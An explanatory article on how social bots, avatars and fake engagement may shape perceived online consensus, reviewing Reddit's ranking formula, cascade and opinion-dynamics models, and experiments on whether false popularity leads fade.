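# Social bots and avatars as drivers of short-term consensus online, and why the effect is hard to measure

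## Bots, avatars, popularity counts and rankings

Most social platforms show users what other users have chosen, through counts of votes, shares and views and through trending lists. Readers often take these popularity signals as a sign of what most people think. But the signals count accounts, and one person can hold many accounts, so an operator can use social bots and avatars to make an opinion, a post or a product look more popular than it is. Doing so costs little. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that tests how easily outsiders can buy engagement, spent €252 on a campaign around paid advertisements on five platforms and got 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 inauthentic comments. Researchers disagree about whether the false impression lasts or fades before it matters, and whether anyone can currently measure it.

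### Accounts that pass for people

A social bot is an account that is run wholly or partly by software and acts like an ordinary user. In 2011 James Caverlee's team at Texas A&M University caught thousands of them on Twitter by opening accounts that posted gibberish no person would want to read. The accounts gained many followers anyway, and the team found that these were social bots that followed strangers blindly to build up contacts.

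An avatar is an invented online person with a name, a face and a history. A human operator, software or both may run it. One well-documented avatar system is AIMS (Advanced Impact Media Solutions), the software of a group of Israeli contractors known as Team Jorge, after the alias of its leader, Tal Hanan. Between July and December 2022, journalists attended Hanan's sales demonstrations by posing as agents of an African leader who wanted an election postponed. Andrzejewski (2023) describes the demonstrations in *Team Jorge*, written for Forbidden Stories, the consortium that ran the investigation. The avatars Hanan showed had accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Amazon. He said that one of them, Shannon Aiken, was used to order sex toys to the home of a client's political rival.

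Hanan put the number of avatars at more than 30,000, but this was a sales claim made to people he took for buyers, according to the Guardian's report, reproduced by CryptoID. Reporters in the consortium identified about 2,000 linked accounts on Facebook and Twitter, which is a minimum rather than an estimate of the total. As a test, they had the AIMS avatars spread #RIP_Emmanuel, a false rumour about the death of an emu that had become an internet star that summer. They then used the hashtag to find other accounts under the same control, which led them to some 20 disinformation campaigns on almost every continent. The test showed that the avatars existed and acted together on command, but nobody measured how many real people believed the rumour. Hanan also claimed to have worked on "33 presidential campaigns, 27 of which were successful". Andrzejewski calls this claim difficult to verify,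 and Hanan denied any wrongdoing.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked, whereas the other two terms describe a single account. In November 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed nearly 4,800 accounts that someone in China had made to look American, with false photographs, names and locations. According to Fortune (2023), they mostly reshared real posts by politicians and news outlets, both liberal and conservative. A reader looking at one such account would have had little evidence that it was fake, because the signs were details repeated across accounts. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* reports that nine of 85 accounts Meta had attributed to China gave their home as Nashville, Arkansas, a town of just over 4,000 people.

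The categories overlap, and AIMS falls under all of them. Hanan himself described the tool as "semi-auto", and one of his associates said that a single operator could hold 300 profiles. In the demonstration, some years before avatars run by today's language models, Hanan typed in a few keywords about Chad's ruling family and the software produced ten hostile tweets in twelve seconds. Such an account is hard to classify as bot or human because a person chooses the message and a program writes and posts it. In troll farms, paid staff run many invented personas by hand. *Visual Identities in Troll Farms* (Bastos, 2025) takes as its starting point the operation that one such farm, Russia's Internet Research Agency, ran around the 2016 US election. The agency's accounts could be avatars and coordinated inauthentic behaviour without any software. A lone hobbyist's social bot is automated but not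 coordinated with anything. The trade has continued since 2023. In June 2026, Indicator reported that Viginum, the French agency that watches for foreign interference, had named another Israeli firm, "BlackCore", as being behind a smear operation against French mayoral candidates.

### How a count turns into attention

Fake accounts matter mainly because platforms use popularity signals to decide what to show. A platform counts votes, comments or shares and ranks posts partly by the count. The posts at the top get most of the exposure, and some of the people who see them vote or comment, which changes the next count. Fake votes look just like real ones, so a post that they put in the lead can then gain real votes without further help from fake accounts, making its lead partly genuine.

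How strong the loop is depends on the ranking rule, and platforms rarely publish theirs. Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topic communities where users vote posts up or down, once did. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, set out the "hot" formula that then ordered its posts. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes it was

hot = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (posting time in seconds) / 45,000

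with the posting time counted from a fixed moment in December 2005. A programmer writing on Coderwall quoted the function from Reddit's own code, with the same logarithm and the same constant.

The vote and time terms are in the same units, so votes can be converted into time. One unit equals 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. Going from one net vote to ten raises the logarithm from 0 to 1, which puts a post level with a one-vote post submitted 12.5 hours later. The next ninety votes, from ten to a hundred, add only another 12.5 hours.

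| Net votes | Logarithm | Head start over a one-vote post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 1 | 12.5 hours |
| 100 | 2 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 | 37.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 4 | 50 hours |

This is why early votes counted for so much. Nine extra votes raised a post with one vote as much as being half a day newer would have, but raised a post with a thousand votes only as much as being about three minutes newer. The larger boost kept a post higher on the page during the hours when most of its potential readers visited.

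The quoted code and Miller's statement of the formula apply the sign of the net vote differently, and the difference shows how much the first few votes can matter. In the Coderwall version, the sign multiplied the time term. By mid-2014 that term had reached roughly 6,000, so a post one vote above zero scored about 6,000 and a post one vote below zero scored about minus 6,000, beneath almost everything on the site. Miller's version, which includes a change Reddit had made shortly before, applies the sign to the vote term instead, so a post at minus one scores the same as a post of the same age at plus one.

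Reddit's ranking formula favored newer posts by giving them a higher starting value, while the value of older posts did not decay. To hold its place against new posts with similar votes, a post needed ten times as many net votes every 12.5 hours, so a hundred times as many after 25 hours and ten thousand times as many after 50. No post can keep that up for long. Olson's *The window of virality on Reddit* (2014) found that most front-page posts were under 12 hours old, and that a post with 4,000 net votes could rank below one with 3,000. Under the formula, the post with 3,000 only had to be about 94 minutes newer.

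Miller also showed what kind of visitor such a ranking suits. In his model, visitors reload the page at random, gain something from a new story they like, lose as much from a new story they dislike, and get nothing from one they have already seen. The chance that a story is still new to a visitor falls exponentially with its age. Multiplying that chance by the expected liking and taking logarithms gives a formula very close to Reddit's, tuned to a person who visits every 5.43 hours. Reddit's version lacks a term that divides by the total number of votes. Without it, a post with 1,000 upvotes and no downvotes ranked level with a post of the same age that had 5,500 up and 4,500 down. A high rank under the old formula therefore meant that a post was recent and had drawn many votes, not that nearly everyone agreed with it.

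### What an audit found after the formula

Reddit no longer uses the hot formula and does not disclose what replaced it. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) audited r/popular, the site-wide trending feed, under the later system. The study recorded the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts. The average post stayed in the top 100 for 6.1 hours.

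A post with twice as many votes in the past ten minutes as another had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 at the next snapshot. Posts with twice as many total comments had 92% higher odds, and posts twice as old had 39% lower odds. Unexpectedly, posts with twice the total score had 48% lower odds. Chan and colleagues suspect that score is related to something they did not measure, and their models leave most of the variation unexplained.

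In the 2026 version of their study, Chan and colleagues tried to separate cause from correlation by comparing snapshots of posts matched on age, rank, title and past comments. Posts with more than 11 comments in the past ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up next and about 12% lower odds of moving down. Climbing at least one place raised the rate of new comments by about 8%, and climbing five or more raised it by about 10%. These results suggest a feedback loop between comments and rank on a real feed. The effects are modest, however, and the researchers planted no activity themselves. A post about breaking news may also climb and fill with comments for the same outside reason, and matching on a few features will not fully remove that influence. The study therefore makes the loop credible but doesn't show how much it would amplify a fake boost.

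In December 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that new users would no longer see r/popular. Heise online's *More personalization* described the change as a farewell to the "front page of the internet". In October 2026 Reddit began splitting its home feed into a personalised For You tab and a Following tab that holds only the communities a user has joined (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book*). When everyone sees a different order, outsiders have no single ranking to record.

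### What could change, and what to count

Pushing a post upward with fake accounts may affect three different outcomes. The first is perceived consensus, which is readers' idea of what most people think. This can be wrong even without bots. In *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, Huffman himself complained that r/popular showed what the most active users liked, "which is not the same thing" as what was most popular. The second is readers' own opinions, which may not change, since a person can conclude from a vote count that everyone else favours a policy and still oppose it. The third is the long-run ranking, the order in which items stand once choices have settled, well after any manipulation. Early fake downloads could give a song a lasting place in a chart because more people heard it and liked it, even if none of them formed any view about the majority. An experiment that measures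 one of these outcomes does not measure the other two.

Claims about the size of the bot problem have a similar weakness. On a hypothetical platform where 900 people post once a day and 100 social bots post nine times a day, bots are 10% of the accounts and write 50% of the posts. If the ranking places most of those posts where few people see them, they might be 2% of what people see. None of these percentages measures the bots' effect, which is the difference between what people thought or chose and what they would have thought or chosen without the bots. The effect could be zero if the people who saw the posts already agreed with them, or far larger than the percentages suggest. Nine early fake votes on a post that ends up with 3,000 are 0.3% of its total, but under Reddit's old formula they raised its ranking as much as posting it 12.5 hours later would have.

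There are three main views of what fake popularity does. The first is that a few fake accounts, acting early or persistently, can tip a community towards an opinion that then sustains itself without them, which is known as lock-in. The second is that a false lead shrinks as later people choose by their own judgement, so the long-run ranking hardly changes. Both can be true of the same campaign if it leaves people with a wrong idea of what the majority thinks but the ranking ends up as it would have been. The third is that current methods cannot settle the question, because researchers cannot reliably tell which accounts are bots or which movements are staged.

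A bot score is a classifier's estimate of how likely an account is to be automated. Its usefulness depends on the base rate, the true share of bots among the accounts being tested. Coordinated groups of accounts are hard to identify because of organic sharing, in which real people post, vote or share of their own accord, often sharing the same thing at the same moment. Researchers therefore need a null model, a calculation of how similar accounts' activity would be without any coordination.

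## The view that a few fake accounts can shift a community for good

On this view, bots can shift a community for good without winning any arguments, because people watch what others choose and say, and each person who goes along with an apparent majority makes it look larger to the next. Klinger, a researcher quoted by Freie Universität Berlin, warns that bots may serve to "fake social majorities". A fake majority becomes real once enough real people join it. Most of the support for this view comes from models, which differ on what would make the shift permanent.

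### Copying the people who went first

Economists call one route to lock-in an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described it in 1992, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reviews the research that followed. Suppose people choose one at a time between two apps, A and B, and A is better. Each person has a private hint, such as a friend's remark, that is right 60% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier choices but not the hints behind them, and anyone whose evidence is evenly split follows their own hint.

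If the first two people both choose B, the third can work out that both had hints for B. Even if the third person's own hint favours A, the evidence is two to one for B, so they choose B as well. Their choice reveals nothing about their own hint, so the fourth person and everyone afterwards are in the same position, and a thousand downloads can be based on only two hints.

With these numbers, the crowd settles on the worse app about 31% of the time without interference. One fake download of B at the start raises that to about 58% if everyone takes it for a real one, and two make it certain. The fakes don't need to outnumber real users if they come first. But a cascade is also fragile, because people who realise how little evidence lies behind the downloads should switch when one trustworthy review appears. People who suspect fakes should discount the early count from the start.

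Cumulative advantage can occur without this kind of reasoning. An item that is ahead gains more because it is ahead, as with the Reddit posts that won votes by being near the top of the page. Suppose two posts start with one vote each, and every new voter picks a post with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far. If one post immediately receives three fake votes, it has four votes out of five. Its share may then rise or fall, but the average over many repetitions stays at 80% however many people vote. If the same three fake votes are added when each post has 100 votes, the post has 103 out of 203, or about 51%.

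In this example, people ignore the quality of posts. On a real site, whether the lead lasts depends on how much people copy one another compared with how much they judge for themselves. Experiments with planted votes can test this.

### People who stop speaking

Bots may also affect who speaks. The spiral of silence is a theory from political science in which people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet to avoid isolation, which makes their side look smaller and leads more of them to fall silent. *Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) turned the theory into an agent-based model, a simulation in which many people, called agents, follow simple rules on a network.

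Each agent holds one of two opinions, for or against, and never changes it. Each also has a fixed willingness to self-censor, between 0 and 1, and a confidence level that moves. At every step the agent counts the neighbours who are speaking:

opinion climate = (supporters − opponents) / (supporters + opponents)

The agent adds the result to a running total s, which cannot fall below zero, and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1:

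confidence = 2 / (1 + e^(−s)) − 1

An agent whose confidence exceeds its willingness to self-censor speaks. Any other agent stays silent, and its neighbours leave it out of their counts.

An agent with a running total of 0.6 has a confidence of 0.29. If its willingness to self-censor is 0.2, its confidence is higher, so it speaks. Three of its neighbours agree with it and three disagree, which leaves the total unchanged. Two bots then join the side that disagrees. The climate becomes (3 − 5)/8, or −0.25, so the total drops to 0.35 and confidence to 0.17, which is below 0.2. The agent falls silent after one step, and every neighbour who agreed with it has lost a visible supporter.

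In the simulations of Ross and colleagues, one opinion usually came to dominate, and the most central agent's opinion decided which one 60–70% of the time. In a highly polarised setting, bots making up 2–4% of the network were enough to tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, depending on their position and the network's density. When a population starts evenly split, either side should win about half the time by chance, so the bots seem to have raised their side's chances from one in two to two in three, a large effect for so few accounts but well short of control over the outcome.

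Under these rules, agents can stay silent after the bots leave. Once all the speaking neighbours of a silenced agent are opponents, the climate around it stays at −1 and its confidence stays at zero. Perceived consensus remains distorted, even though no agent has changed its mind.

In *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks*, Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2024) let opinions change as well. Their agents average their contacts' views, and fall silent when too few contacts hold a view close to their own. If a silent agent's earlier posts vanish, a group in which everyone hears everyone else still reaches consensus. If the posts remain visible, even such a group can stay divided, because silent agents still influence others through their old posts. Most platforms keep old posts, so a majority faked by bots may silence its opponents without ever changing their minds.

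### Why a bot with less influence may reach farther

Misinformation researchers have been puzzled that bots' messages often travel fast and far even though bots tend to have few human contacts. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) argue that having few contacts helps to explain the spread. They adapted Robert Axelrod's well-known model of how culture spreads. Their main simulations put 144 agents in a ring, each linked to its 12 nearest neighbours. Every agent holds three beliefs, each of which comes in three versions. At each step, one agent sends another a belief, and the receiver adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs the two already have in common, so agents who agree on nothing never influence each other.

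Unlike the other agents, the bot never changes its beliefs, and it holds one belief that no other agent holds at the start. Keijzer and Mäs measured the bot's success by how many agents held that belief once no further change was possible.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on two beliefs. A very active bot soon replaces both of Ana's beliefs with its own. Ana then has nothing in common with Ben, so she can't pass anything on to him. A less active bot replaces only one, so Ana and Ben still share a belief. One message in three then gets through, and some of those messages carry the bot's belief to Ben, who can pass it on to people the bot never reaches.

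Keijzer and Mäs varied the bot's contacts from 5% to 95% of the agents, and its share of all messages over the same range, with 25 runs for each of the 100 combinations. When the bot sent 15% of the messages, giving it more contacts raised adoption among direct contacts from 5% to 73% but cut it among everyone else from 79% to 4%. These are probably shares of the whole population, since a bot connected to 5% of agents can hardly convert more than 5% directly. If so, total adoption was 84% for the bot with the fewest contacts and 77% for the bot with the most. Raising the bot's share of messages reduced adoption more. When the bot had the most contacts, adoption among them fell from 84% to 55% as its share of messages rose.

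The pattern held when agents posted to all their contacts at once, and when Keijzer and Mäs rewired the network at random. Results with weak bots also varied more from run to run. But even the least active bot in the main runs sent 5% of all messages, more than seven times an ordinary agent's share, and kept sending them until every belief had settled. The model's rules also help make the shift permanent, because agents who share no beliefs never influence each other again, and no agent tests a belief against anything outside the network.

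### What remains when the bot stops

Averaging models make it easier to see how long an effect should last. In these, each person repeatedly moves to a weighted average of the views around them. Suppose people's private support for some policy is 40%. In each round everyone gives a weight of 0.3 to that private view, 0.05 to a bot that always reports 100% support, and the remaining 0.65 to the group's current average:

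new average = 0.3 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.65 × old average

The average settles at 17 / 0.35, or about 49%, where the old and new values are equal. The bot has a twentieth of the weight but moves the group a seventh of the way towards its own position, because it also influences people indirectly, through the group average.

When the bot stops, people shift the weight they gave it to the group average. Their private views then pull the average back towards 40%, and the gap shrinks by 30% each round. The table compares a bot that ran until the average settled with one that ran for a single round.

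| Rounds after the bot stops | Support after a long push | Support after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6% | 43.0% |
| 1 | 46.0% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 41.5% |
| 3 | 42.9% | 41.0% |
| 4 | 42.1% | 40.7% |
| 5 | 41.4% | 40.5% |

A sustained campaign shifts opinion for as long as it lasts, while the shift from a brief one disappears. Two researchers could therefore accurately report opposite findings if one measured support during the campaign and the other measured it five rounds later. Keeping a campaign running costs more than a one-day burst, though operators who hand their avatars to language models may be able to do it cheaply.

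The result changes if people have no private view. With a weight of 0.05 on the bot and 0.95 on the group, average support slowly rises to 100%. If the bot stops after five rounds, support stays at about 54%, because people have no private view to return to. *Input-to-Output Stability and Consensus Control of Opinion Dynamics on Graph State-Space* (2026) includes a simulation of this kind, in which everyone hears everyone else. The group first agrees on a value of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. New agents who all hold the value 0.8 then join at regular intervals, and the mean opinion moves towards 0.8. Averaging therefore makes a shift last only when people have little to go on except one another, which is more plausible for an obscure product or a new rumour than for a long-standing political dispute.

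*Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe, August 2026) gives a more general account of a constant bot. It models people who repeatedly express a yes or a no and remember only a limited, possibly delayed, part of what their contacts have expressed. A person's belief is the probability that they will express a yes. The bot says yes with a fixed probability, called its strength. Singh and colleagues prove that one bot raises everyone's settled belief if and only if its strength is greater than the level at which the network would have settled without it. The shape of the network doesn't affect this threshold, provided that people respond to remembered opinions in the same way and tend to follow them.

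When the bot has the same weight α on everyone, the settled belief is

((1 − α)c + α × strength) / (1 − (1 − α)m)

where c is a constant pull towards yes and m is the total weight on remembered opinions. The worked example fits this formula, with α = 0.05, c ≈ 0.126, m ≈ 0.684 and a strength of 1, and the answer is again about 49%. The threshold, c / (1 − m), is 40%. A bot that said yes 40% of the time would change nothing, and one that said yes 30% of the time would pull support down.

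The theorem supports part of the lock-in view, since a single persistent account can shift a whole network, even if only slightly. Singh and colleagues also show that bots on opposite sides of the threshold can cancel each other out. But they prove that a network without bots always settles at the same point, wherever it starts, so in their model the network returns to that point after the bot is removed. They assume a constant pull that keeps people from simply following the group, as the private view does in the example.

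Azzimonti and Fernandes (2018), in *Social Media Networks, Fake News, and Polarization*, asked whether a steady supply of accurate information could overcome persistent bots. They simulated a network of about 4,000 people, calibrated to Twitter's structure. Each person regularly received unbiased information and also learned from friends, while two bots constantly sent out false news. Only 15% of the people believed the false news directly, but substantial misinformation remained in the long run because others picked it up from friends. The bots lost influence when people listened only to those with sufficiently similar views, which gave the unbiased information time to take effect. Since the bots never stopped, these simulations are evidence about the effects of continuous bot activity.

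### Two early demonstrations

The models have some support from field evidence. Aiello, Deplano and colleagues (2014), in *People are Strange when you're a Stranger*, found theirs by accident. Their automated account visited profiles on aNobii, a social network for book lovers, about twice a month to collect data. Its own profile was empty. In July 2010 the site changed its settings so that each visit left a trace the profile's owner could see, and people began writing to the account. By the end it had received 2,435 public messages from 1,263 users. Only one user, a well-known writer, had received messages from more people.

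In November 2011 the team used the account to send about 3,000 suggestions that one user connect with another. Over the next 36 hours, 361 users made at least one new connection, and 52% of them followed the bot's suggestion. That is about 188 people, or roughly 6% of the suggestions. The response is striking for an account with no identity, but adding a contact on a book site takes little effort, and the experiment did not involve opinions.

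When Aiello and colleagues paused the bot's visits from February to September 2011, almost nobody wrote to it. The messages returned at their old pace when the visits resumed. After fifteen rounds, the bot's popularity still depended on its visits, as the averaging example with private views would lead one to expect.

Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, studied a much larger operation. Groups of accounts in Turkey posted the same phrase at almost the same moment and deleted the posts soon afterwards, but Twitter's trending list still counted them. They identified more than 19,000 fake trends and at least 108,000 accounts, some of which belonged to real people whose logins the operators had obtained. They estimated that such trends made up at least 47% of Turkey's top five daily trends and at least 20% of the global top ten. They reported the problem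 to Twitter in 2019 and again in 2020, and the operations were still running in February 2021. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes operators who used the same accounts in many attacks.

These pushes were very short, so they make a good test of whether fake activity can start a real movement. One fake trend was a slogan for a candidate in the 2019 rerun of the Istanbul election, which popular users later adopted and spread widely. Another was a hostile slogan about Syrians, which drew in the wider public and caused a controversy. A third, an advertisement for a café, attracted nobody except the accounts that had planted it. Fake popularity got all three phrases onto the trending list, and people then took up the ones that touched on something they already cared about. The Istanbul slogan might well have trended without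 help. Elmas and colleagues showed that bots could capture a popularity signal on a national scale, but they did not track anyone's opinions, so their study does not show that bots shifted a country's views.

### Influence weights that nobody has measured

The main objection to the models is that they use assumed influence weights, not measured ones. In the worked example, a weight of 0.05 on the bot raises support from 40% to about 49%. If the weight were 0.01, with the other 0.04 going to the group average, support would settle just under 42%. No one knows which weight is closer to the truth for a given bot on a given platform, and people may give a different weight to an account they suspect or one that has already annoyed them.

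Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018) relied more on real data than most in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*. They collected follower networks from Twitter, used a neural network to estimate users' opinions from their posts, and treated accounts that posted more as more influential. They then calculated where opinions would settle with and without the suspected bots. In a network of users who discussed a 2016 US presidential debate, bots were 0.5% of accounts, and in the model they moved average opinion from 0.58 to 0.43, where 1 is fully pro-Trump. In a network about Brexit, bots were 5.6% of accounts and made almost no difference.

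In the debate analysis, opinion moved against Trump even though pro-Trump bots outnumbered anti-Trump bots by 260 to 136. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues traced this to the anti-Trump bots' higher posting rates. When they gave every account the same posting rate, the bots moved the average from 0.23 to 0.25, a much smaller shift in the opposite direction. The size and direction of the effect estimated for the same accounts in the same network can therefore depend on the assumption about how posting turns into influence.

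Modellers have several replies. Aranda and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which people formed opinions by something like averaging, and meta-analyses which found that people online are less willing to speak when they think few others agree with them. Those findings support the general form of the rules, but they do not show how much weight a bot should have. The theorem of Singh and colleagues is a better answer on one point, since under its assumptions the weights affect the size of a single bot's effect but not its direction.

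Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues also compared their model's output with the opinions they had estimated from posts. The averages were fairly close, at 0.42 against 0.40 in the debate network and 0.25 against 0.34 in the Brexit one, and the correlations across users were 0.43 and 0.78. This is evidence that the model captures something about who believes what. But people tend to follow accounts they already agree with, so a model could predict a person's opinion well from their contacts even if those contacts had never influenced anyone. The check also covers only the network with its bots, because nobody could observe the same network without them.

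That comparison is hard to get. In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) find it difficult to imagine an ethical experiment that would test their predictions. In their model, people repost from a feed of limited length, and bots fill it with worthless but appealing posts. The average quality of what circulates falls sharply once people follow about 1% of the bots. Lou and colleagues instead compared the model with patterns from real platforms. It reproduced the findings that low-quality articles can spread as widely as good ones and that human posts of such articles increase faster than bot posts. These matches are encouraging, but with other settings for how many people follow bots and how appealing the bots' posts are, the model can also make low-quality posts spread more widely than good ones, so a match with one pattern doesn't establish how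 strongly real bots affect what spreads.

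## The view that false popularity fades

Models of lasting influence depend on how much weight people give to fake accounts, which nobody has measured. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt proposed a test that doesn't require that measurement. He accepts that people copy what looks popular, but claims they rarely copy enough to keep a worse option ahead, so a false lead usually shrinks as more people choose.

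### The condition for lock-in

Suppose people choose one at a time between options A and B, and each of them sees how many earlier people chose either. A is the worse option but has an early lead. For the population to lock in on A, it must reach a point where A is ahead and

chance that the next person picks A ≥ share of earlier people who picked A

When the chance that a new person picks option A is lower than A's current share of choices, new choices reduce that share, and the next person has less reason to pick A.

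In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would pick A without seeing any counts, but 95% of the early choosers happen to pick it. If the next group's choices fall halfway between their own taste and the count, 55% of them pick A. That is a large increase over 15%, and researchers who stopped there could report that the false lead had worked, but it is well below 95%. If this second group is as large as the first, A's visible share falls to 75%, so only 45% of the third group pick A. The table applies the same rule to later groups.

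| Group | Share of the group picking A | Visible share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 55% | 75% |
| 3 | 45% | 65% |
| 4 | 40% | 59% |
| 5 | 37% | 54% |
| 6 | 35% | 51% |
| 7 | 33% | 49% |

From the third group on, most newcomers prefer B, but A keeps its visible majority until the seventh group because the early choices stay in the tally. A's share keeps falling towards 15%, but it takes more than 300 groups to come within five points of that level.

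The lead would fade even if people gave the count 90% of the weight, because a weighted average of 15% and a higher current share is always below the current share. The averaging model in which people kept a private view returned to its starting point for much the same reason. Lock-in requires people to react more strongly to the count, for example by picking A 80% of the time when they see that 70% picked it.

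### What "quality" means

Van de Rijt calls an option "better" if at least half of people would choose it when the counts are equal or hidden, regardless of its merit. If most people would believe a false rumour on their own, the rumour is "better" by this definition, and self-correction would restore its popularity after a campaign against it.

The definition makes the claim testable. A researcher can measure quality in a control group that sees no counts, then check whether a second group, shown a false lead, ends up with the same majority. If the researcher inferred quality from final popularity instead, the most popular option would always count as the best.

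The claim is about which option ends up ahead, not how far ahead. If 60% of people prefer B unaided and B finishes with 90%, copying has exaggerated the difference but kept the order, and van de Rijt agrees that this happens often. Average ratings are a further problem because they have no order to restore. *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to them and finds that some rating systems correct themselves. Others settle on a wrong average whatever their early history, or on one of several averages depending on that history.

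### Evidence that people copy too little

Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experimental studies, including some with planted donations, review ratings and download counts. In each, the false lead shifted people's choices by less than its own size. The oldest was Solomon Asch's work on conformity in the 1950s, in which people said which of three lines matched another after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. People repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time when the actors were unanimous, and 9% when one person had already answered correctly.

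He also used an experiment by Goeree's team that tested information cascades. Each participant saw a ball drawn from one of two urns and all the earlier guesses about which urn it was, then guessed, earning money if correct. Participants relied on their own ball too much for a cascade to hold. The next guess was wrong 77% of the time when about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, and 57% of the time when 64% were wrong.

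That result depends on how good the private evidence is. Hino, Irie and colleagues (2015) ran a similar guessing game with urns of different mixtures in *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment*. When a ball pointed to the right urn only five or six times in nine, the first person's guess kept some influence however many people followed. When it did so seven or eight times in nine, the influence died out. A planted early lead should therefore last longest where people's own information is least reliable.

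### Seven false starts

The earlier experiments all ended before the counts had settled, so van de Rijt ran a longer one. He recruited 5,068 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and gave each a dollar whatever they answered. They made seven choices, each between two options, about household objects, wallpaper, modern art, song fragments, a visual puzzle, environmental measures, and film stars as candidates for US president. He had used a pilot study of 1,005 people to find pairs that divided opinion, because copying should be strongest when people find it hard to decide.

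A control group of 529 people saw no vote counts, and fewer of them chose option A than option B. Another 3,457 people saw counts that falsely showed A ahead. These counts started at 100 to 138 votes for A and 7 to 9 for B, which gave A about 93% of the votes. The software then added each person's real choice to the count.

About half of the first 100 people chose A, so the false lead swayed them. The next 100 chose it somewhat less often, and later participants consistently preferred B. By the end, B had a majority on all seven questions.

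| Question | Chose A, no counts shown | Chose A, false lead shown |
|---|---|---|
| Houseware | 38.3% | 37.9% |
| Wallpaper | 40.2% | 41.1% |
| Visual test | 31.2% | 33.7% |
| Modern art | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| Music | 40.7% | 40.3% |
| Elections | 39.6% | 42.6% |
| Green ideas | 31.0% | 35.5% |

Only the result for green ideas differs from the control group by more than chance would readily explain. On that question, honest counts also exaggerated the majority. When both options started from zero, 23.5% of people chose A, compared with 31% of those who saw no counts.

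This is good evidence against permanent lock-in from counts alone, since the false lead was extreme and van de Rijt chose pairs that were easy to sway. But correction took many people. If 40% of newcomers choose A, a false lead of 100 votes shrinks by 20 for every 100 newcomers, so the counts are equal after about 500. A post that attracts 50 voters would still show the false majority after all of them had voted. The participants also had little at stake, and all of them saw both options side by side, which users of a feed often don't.

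### When a narrow lead is enough

Van de Rijt later helped to find cases in which false leads do last. In *The marginal majority effect*, which he co-authored, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) proved his lock-in condition as a theorem for choices between two options. They found that copying would meet this condition if an option's appeal jumped suddenly when it took the lead, however small the lead.

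Suppose 40% of people would choose A and 60% would choose B if the counts were equal. If people care a great deal about who is winning, A's chance of being chosen might be 25% when it is just behind and 55% when it is just ahead. Once A has 51% of the votes, the next person picks it 55% of the time, so the narrow majority sustains itself. If the chance rose only from 35% to 45%, the majority would fade. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that lock-in is possible whenever the jump, 30 points in the first example, is larger than the 20-point gap in appeal.

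They checked this against three experiments, counting lock-in whenever the less appealing option was ahead at the end of at least one run. Lock-in never occurred in van de Rijt's seven questions. It occurred in 19 of 20 questions in an experiment on US politics, where participants learned whether Republicans or Democrats were more in favour of a statement but not by how much, and in 13 of 30 in an experiment on trivia. Across all three, it occurred in 28 of the 29 questions where the jump exceeded the gap, and in 5 of the 26 where it did not.

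The runs in the second and third experiments involved 230 people or fewer, so some of these majorities might have faded later. Gelastopoulos and colleagues also estimated the jumps from the same data they used to count lock-in, and a check on separate data gave only moderate support. Still, the results rule out a general claim that crowds correct themselves. Seeing earlier votes can also make crowds less accurate. In one session that Frey and van de Rijt report in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, people who saw earlier votes reached the correct majority on 17 of 25 questions, while people who voted alone reached it on 24.

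The jumps were largest for geometry questions, where many people were probably unsure of the answer, and smaller for matters of taste. How popularity is displayed also matters. In the politics experiment, a party leading by one point looked the same as one leading by forty, so the signal did not weaken as people defected. A trending label or a place at the top of a list also hides the margin, so a narrow lead may give an operator as lasting an effect as a huge one.

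### Counts that cost little to fake

Signalling theory, a branch of economics, offers another reason for false leads to fade. It holds that a visible sign is good evidence of a hidden quality when those who lack the quality find the sign too expensive to imitate. Surfshark (2026), a privacy software company, found fake likes on sale for roughly $10 to $25 per thousand. Users who know that popularity is this cheap to imitate should give like counts little weight. If the people in van de Rijt's example gave the count a quarter of the weight instead of half, only 35% of the second group would pick A.

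Huang and Liu, in *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts*, model the argument as a game. An influencer has either good or poor content. Some users know which, and the others see only the number of followers. When fakes are cheap, a poor influencer buys enough of them to match a good one's count, and the uninformed users, who understand this, treat both as average. If the platform makes fakes more expensive, imitation eventually becomes unprofitable and the count becomes informative again. At intermediate prices, the good influencer may buy fakes too, to keep the poor one from matching its count.

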